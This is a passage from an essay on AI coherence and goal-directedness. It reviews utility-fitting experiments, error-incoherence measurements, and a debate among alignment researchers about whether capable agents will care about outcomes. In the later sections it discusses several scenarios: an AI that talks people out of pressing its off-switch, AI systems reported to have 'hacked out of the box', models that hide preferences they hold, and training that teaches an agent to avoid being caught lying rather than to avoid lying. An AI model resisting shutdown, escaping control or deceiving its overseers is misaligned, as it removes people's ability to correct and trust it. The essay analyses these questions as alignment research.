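where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A close fit to pairs that played no part in the fitting suggests that a single ranking lies behind the answers. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, which is weaker than maximising expected utility, and they tested the latter separately.

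The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, whereas answering by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities. In 20 small two-step processes, they came closer to valuing a starting state according to the endings likely to follow it. If one start leads to the good ending with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2, the Bellman equation requires utilities of 0.7 and 0.2 when the good ending is worth 1 and the other 0. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

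These results show more order than one would expect from a system that repeats scattered opinions. They are weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of it, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to report a preferential gap. A model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent, because presenting the options in both orders splits its answers evenly between them.

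The utilities also describe answers given at one moment, and another of the paper's findings suggests they may not guide consistent plans. When asked to choose between money now and more money later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and then less so. Suppose an agent divides any sum due in n months by 1 + n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because $1,500/14 is more than $1,000/13. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. Its preferences can be transitive on both days and still violate dynamic consistency.

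Different ways of asking can also produce different answers. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, but they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. Anyone trying to predict what the model will do has to decide which answer to trust, and neither comes from observing the model act in the world.

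### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at what models do when they fail. The paper, written with researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asks whether a model's failures resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or behaviour that serves no goal. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

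error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and close to 1 if its failures have no pattern.

Suppose a program has to pass four tests. One model always fails the fourth test, while another fails one test chosen at random each time. Both have an average squared error of 1/4. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model passes each test three times in four, so its squared bias is (1/4)² = 1/16, its variance is 3/16 and its error-incoherence is (3/16)/(1/4) = 0.75.

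Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On every task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though they were about equally accurate.

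Size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step optimiser. These became more accurate with size, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Averaging over several attempts reduced error-incoherence. Allowing more reasoning also reduced it, but the effect was small compared with the natural difference between long and short attempts. Hägele and colleagues expect very capable systems to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than through the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

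That forecast depends on what the number measures. In the programming tasks, where a model either passes or fails each test, suppose it passes test j with probability pⱼ. Its error-incoherence is then

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / Σ (1 − pⱼ).

Error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass a randomly chosen failed test if it tried again. With a single test, it equals the pass rate, so when a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 99%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.99. (The multiple-choice results use a different measure of error, for which this rule doesn't hold.) It is useful to know that another attempt would often fix a failure, but a highly reliable agent can have a high score simply because its few remaining errors are random.

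Error-incoherence is measured on the results of a task, against a target the testers choose, so it can't show whether a model is coherent in the sense of maximising some utility function of its own. The loop traveller never varies her route, so if the task is to reach J from F in three steps, her error is all bias and her score is 0. She would get the same score if she were determined to end in F. An agent whose only goal is to avoid the right answer can give scattered wrong answers while pursuing that goal perfectly.

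The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, AI models, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and other groups ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. But the survey's questions about coherence mixed two ideas: whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and whether the entity undermines itself. By the first measure, a large company with many projects is less coherent than a thermostat, which does only one thing, even if none of the company's projects interferes with another. The company may also waste more of its potential than it did with ten employees and still achieve far more. So even if more intelligent entities do look messier, they are not necessarily worse at getting what they want.

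### What success at many goals reveals

The same behaviour can fit different pairs of goals and beliefs, so an observer who can assign the goals has only the beliefs left to infer. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently wide range of goals, its policy reveals the transition probabilities of its environment.

The goals are about sequences of events, so they are defined over histories. The agent must have *bounded regret*, meaning its chance of achieving each goal is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The environment must be a Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other.

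The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a bus from F reaches J nine times in ten and otherwise stays in F. We ask the traveller to achieve one of two things over her next 100 attempts to take this bus: signal "low" first and then arrive at most k times, or signal "high" first and then arrive more than k times. If she always maximises her chance of success, she signals "high" for k = 89, because the probability of more than 89 arrivals is 0.58. She signals "low" for k = 90, because the probability of at most 90 arrivals is 0.55. We can infer from where she switches that the bus reaches J about 90% of the time, even though she never stated a probability.

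The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it only needs to achieve 80% of the best possible chance of success, it may still signal "high" for k = 90, but not for k = 91, where "high" would succeed only 32% of the time and "low" 68%. Longer sequences of attempts give more accurate estimates. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers a model of the whole environment.

The result shows that the agent's policy contains information about the probabilities, but the agent need not store them in a form that anyone could find by looking inside it. The result doesn't cover agents that are good only at achieving things one step ahead, since they can succeed without revealing the probabilities.

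It also leaves open what the agent would do without an assigned goal. If a courier could reach any city named on her slip, by any route we asked for, we would learn a lot about the buses. But on a day with no slip, she might stay in F.

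## Whether capable agents will care about outcomes

We can't tell from the courier's skill whether she has goals of her own or, if she does, what they are about. The same questions arise for very capable AI systems, and Yudkowsky begins his answer with how such systems come to exist.

### The argument from optimisation

Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that whatever makes an agent very capable will also remove its wasteful behaviour. The argument has five premises:

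1. An agent that violates the axioms of probability or expected utility will follow a dominated plan in some situations.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated plans when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If people can predict a large violation in advance, the agent can find and remove it too.
4. Very capable agents will have undergone strong and general optimisation.
5. If people can't predict any particular violation, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

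He concludes that very capable agents will look coherent to people.

The optimisation can come from several places. A passenger who notices that he is $150 poorer may change his habits. His programmers may see the taxi bills and correct him, or a training process may favour agents that keep their money. None of these corrections requires knowing a theorem, because each is a response to particular losses.

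Perfect coherence takes too much computation for an agent with limited time, so Yudkowsky limits the claim to violations that people can predict. For example, the probability that two statements are both true can't exceed the probability of either one, but an agent can break this rule without noticing. Suppose someone asks it how likely a theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the agent may give a higher number the second time, even without new evidence.

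Yudkowsky also lists ways the argument could fail. Some violations of coherence may do too little harm to be worth removing. There may be a better theory of choice that nobody has discovered. Somebody might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing the system from changing itself. He gives only a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation, and he warns designers not to rely on a safety plan that fails if the agent turns out not to be coherent.

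The list omits the argument's most important premise, which is that the agent's preferences are about future states of the world and not about its own conduct or its past. For example, Yudkowsky assumes that the taxi passenger wants to keep his money, but the passenger must also not enjoy the rides. Without the premise about future states, optimisation could make the loop traveller better at catching buses and never give her a reason to get off.

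In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes uses an example from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, in which a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting entertainment for his money.

### Where the premise could come from

Shah argues that the coherence theorems can't show that capable agents will care about outcomes, since a utility function over histories can fit any deterministic policy. Such agents may still care about outcomes, but in his view we can't infer this from their intelligence and the theorems alone. A system might predict the future very accurately and yet choose its actions without using the predictions.

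He argues that the theorems alone don't show that AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive choices. It would be very strange if transitivity alone implied that a machine would take over the world, so the case for danger must rest on some other assumption.

Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect capable agents to care about outcomes. People may want systems that achieve goals, and a programmer who specifies an explicit utility function will probably choose a fairly simple one about outcomes. He later said that training large neural networks with deep reinforcement learning would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems. These are claims about what people will build and what training does, so evidence can count for or against them.

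Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Shah's essay, accepted his main argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had made the mistake it corrects. On Kosoy's reading, the theorems were meant to show how to model an agent already assumed to pursue goals, not to prove that an agent has goals. Kosoy still thinks goal-directed agents deserve most of the attention, because they are the main source of danger and may also be the best defence against it. Protecting the world from a dangerous AI would take elaborate long-term plans, and making such plans is almost the definition of being goal-directed.

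Shah used Google Maps as an example of a program that finds plans people want without trying to gain resources or keep itself running. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a map somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources help with most goals. Having a person carry out the plan wouldn't make much difference if the person couldn't understand it.

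Kosoy's reply explains why a general planner would know that resources are useful. Whether the planner tries to get them depends on how it chooses between plans. If it ranks plans only by their results, it will often choose ones that gather resources. It may reject those plans if it also penalizes anything the user would object to along the way.

### A pressure on agents that already have goals

Shah's argument is about which behaviour the theorems rule out, whereas Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, considers which behaviour they make more likely. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace argues that agents with inconsistent preferences and their makers have similar reasons to fix those preferences, and that consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Even if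 every kind of behaviour remains possible, these pressures could make some kinds much more common.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. If the program in fact wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

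Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. Knowing what is happening inside can therefore change our predictions even when the outward behaviour is the same.

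Grace also expects that greater coherence will usually make behaviour more goal-directed. Someone who sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate in between, such as twelve, rather than develop a passion for a particular sequence of red and blue balls. He will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and many make the choices in Allais's case that violate independence. An agent with nothing like preferences may face no pressure at all, and one that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays faces none, though its owner might object to the price it pays that day. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate,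 Grace agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. One commenter added that an agent could use a simple rule to protect itself against a particular money pump and leave the rest of its preferences unchanged.

The pressure towards coherence also acts on whatever the agent already cares about. If it cares about outcomes, it should become better at achieving them. But suppose it wants never to lie and never to hurt anyone's feelings, and has no settled way of choosing when the two conflict. Removing that inconsistency would give it a clearer code of conduct, but would not by itself turn its concern for honesty into a concern for some future state of the world.

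After discussing the essay, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah still doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

### Health points

Ngo had already objected to utility functions over momentary states in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. In a comment on Grace's essay, he raised a more basic problem. He said the debate needed an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility more than a better estimate of how likely this was. Grace had appealed to an agent's internal preferences, but in explaining what counts as one, she mentioned a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again describes behaviour, which leaves it open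 to Shah's objection.

He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, or that a surgeon should design an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible.

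Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that theorems about health points would be very useful if they told doctors whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that they could help with that decision, but he objected to using them to understand livers, because that requires knowing about cells and tissues. He thought that understanding an AI system's goals would similarly require an account of its concepts, instincts and desires, and that talk of utilities tends to replace such an account.

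Part of Grace's argument survives Ngo's objection. The couple in the parked car have a real conflict, and we can predict, without assigning either of them a utility function, that they will try to resolve it. But we know about the conflict because we know what a couple is and can ask them. With a neural network, we would have to specify which internal parts count as conflicting preferences before we could estimate how strong the pressure on them is.

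### Wanting results and caring how they come about

An agent can care about outcomes and also about other things. Byrnes proposes an AI that gives each plan two scores: how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the scores, perhaps by averaging them. Suppose one plan scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for control, and another scores 6 and 9. The averages are 5 and 7.5, so the AI picks the second plan, even though it makes fewer paperclips.

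A ranking of final states can express a preference for humans being in control at the end, but not for humans remaining in control throughout. An AI that cared only about the final state could take power now and hand it back later. Whether humans remain in control depends on the whole period, so a preference for it requires a utility function over histories.

Byrnes hopes that such an AI would not rewrite itself to drop its concern for human control, because a plan to do so would score badly on control. It could still make long-term plans, invent things and correct its own code. He points out that people care about both results and conduct and have still invented rocket engines. The design would make the AI less effective at some tasks. An AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, and one that didn't mind removing the oxygen from the atmosphere would have less trouble with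 rust. He also leaves open whether an AI could learn the idea of human control well enough to apply it in strange situations.

A commenter objected that whether people can switch an AI off depends on what would happen if they tried. Suppose the AI most prefers that nobody presses the off-switch, next that someone presses it and the AI shuts down, and least that someone presses it and nothing happens. The AI then has a reason to talk people out of pressing the switch. Byrnes replied that the utility function could also assign lower utility to any history in which the AI manipulates people. That covers manipulation that actually happens, but a history in which nobody presses the switch may not show whether the switch works. Similarly, a utility function over histories can express the traveller's task of always being able to return to F only if the history records which buses are running.

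Byrnes's proposal therefore shows how an agent could plan for the long term without caring only about final states. He doesn't expect agents to be like this by default. He thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who hope to build a powerful AI that never has them.

### Values that depend on the situation

The pseudonymous author DragonGod doubts that intelligent systems have any fixed goal. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod defines strong coherence as choosing, at least approximately, whatever maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod thinks no human or animal does this and that AI systems trained by deep learning probably won't either.

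The alternative comes from *shard theory*, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. It holds that values are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and particular situations trigger. A traveller might want to see the sea when she smells salt air and want to go home when it gets dark, without a single ranking behind both wishes.

DragonGod's main evidence is evolution. Fear, play and friendship helped animals survive and leave offspring, but animals came to value these things for their own sake. Selection for a single result produced creatures with many values, none of which is to have as many descendants as possible. DragonGod accepts that such creatures have reason to avoid dominated plans, but expects them to do this by managing their existing values. One commenter described growing coherence as these values coming to interfere less with each other. Such an agent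 wouldn't want to become a maximiser of one simple function, because it would have to give up things it now cares about.

Another commenter replied that an AI without a fixed goal might still build a maximiser that has one. People don't have fixed goals, and they are designing new kinds of AI. One could put any capable mind in a loop that proposes plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligent system directly, and that training doesn't produce such maximisers. This describes present methods, so it gives little assurance about what a more capable AI could design. DragonGod calls the whole essay low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as they train for longer.

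The evidence from animals counts more strongly against a single fixed utility function than against caring about outcomes. An animal wants to be somewhere safe when it is frightened and to have eaten when it is hungry. Both are future states, even if the animal cares about them at different times.

### Circular trades and training

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment on Shah's essay. He described an agent that has circular preferences among three fruits and pays a penny for each swap. Such an agent will score poorly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, and evolution selects against such behavior in animals in much the same way. Yudkowsky argued that training would eliminate an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, even though one can always imagine an agent that has it.

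His example was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI systems had managed to "hack out of the box". He argued that systems with overwhelming preferences about arbitrary local choices would have been too incoherent to do this. If he is right, the incident suggests that trained systems can pursue an aim through many steps, but we can't tell from it whether they also care about how they act.

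A commenter answered that the case for danger has two parts: a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes, and an argument that a highly competent agent of that kind will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the case needs the first part. Training could well make agents care about outcomes, and the commenter thought that current methods already push in that direction.

The rest of the exchange was partly about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant said the phrase had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. Shah's defenders replied that "developers will keep training AI on long tasks and grading the results" is a forecast about developers. It may be a good forecast, but an argument based on it is different in kind from one based on a theorem about what consistent agents do.

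They illustrated the difference with a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market. Pupils who only want the share prices to show funny numbers, and don't care about ending the lesson with pretend money, will pass up obvious profits. A critic replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and the others would dominate trading. That is true in a market, where people who waste money end up with less of it. Whether anything similar happens to an AI depends on what its training rewards.

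On the bus line, the behaviour that training favours depends on how the trainer grades the traveller. Suppose the trainer checks only whether she is in J after six steps. She gets full marks if she rides straight from F to J and stays there, but also if she goes once round the loop first, since she still reaches J after four steps. If she instead receives a reward of 1 when she settles in J, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step, the direct trip is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.66, so training favours the direct trip. If the trainer rewards her for every ride, training will teach her to ride forever.

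Yudkowsky is therefore right about training that scores later results and penalizes detours, but his critics are right that he needs the additional premise that agents are trained this way. That premise is more useful than the claim that capable agents are coherent, because anyone can examine how a system is trained and judge whether the premise holds.

### What current training grades

Developers train language models with several signals, which reward different things:

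| Training signal | What earns a better score | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | predicting the next word that a person wrote | conduct, one word at a time |
| Human ratings | giving an answer that people prefer | the answer and whatever raters can see of its results |
| Penalty for drifting | staying close to an earlier version of the model | conduct |
| Automatic checks | reaching a correct answer or writing a program that passes its tests | the result |

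Developers call the last method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. If RLVR checks only the final answer, the model gets the same reward however it reached that answer.

The penalty for drifting limits how much the other rewards can change a model's habits. It equals a number β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

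(earlier probability) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the earlier version takes a detour 80% of the time and the direct route 20% of the time, and the reward is now 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. With β = 1, the new version takes the direct route only about 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, it takes the direct route 99.98% of the time. A strong penalty therefore preserves habits that rewarding results would otherwise remove.

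This penalty has become weaker in some kinds of training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the researchers who first trained language models on human feedback continually adjusted the penalty weight β to keep the divergence near a target. Developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR methods have no such penalty. Without it, the score doesn't discourage the model from departing from its earlier behavior unless developers grade behavior in some other way.

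It is less clear how much of a model's ability comes from training on results. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that an AI can achieve impressive things either by searching for actions that lead to results it wants or by copying what skilled people do. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from copying, and that this is why they mostly behave like decent people. In support, he cites 2025 papers by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues that play down what RLVR contributes.

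A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so these papers may soon be out of date. The papers are also about where a model's skill comes from rather than what the model cares about. A fairly small amount of training could redirect abilities learned by imitation.

Byrnes expects that imitating people will eventually stop being enough. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, in the hope that they develop new sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks their errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to judge ideas by their results. Over the centuries, what they had learned from people would matter less and less.

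The commenter replied that people also judge ideas by their results, but social instincts keep most people from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might learn to make discoveries in the same way. Byrnes doubts this, because he thinks language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study but not the learning in between. A model that kept making discoveries without further training on results would be strong evidence against his view.

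Even training that grades only results may not produce an agent that cares about results. The settler who calculates and the settler who reads her choices off a card get the same score while the timetable stays the same. Grading results favours the one who calculates only if the timetable changes often enough to make the card useless. Long and varied tasks are therefore more likely to produce planners than a single task repeated many times. The measurements of language models described earlier don't settle how far training has made them planners. Larger models gave more consistent answers about their preferences, but models' errors were less consistent in longer attempts at a task.

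Grading conduct has its own weakness because a trainer can grade only the conduct she sees. Byrnes warns that an agent that searches for high scores will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If the trainer penalizes only the lies she detects, an agent that never lies gets the same score as one that lies only when nobody can tell. The second agent has learned to care about whether she finds out, which is an outcome, even though she wanted it to have a preference about conduct.
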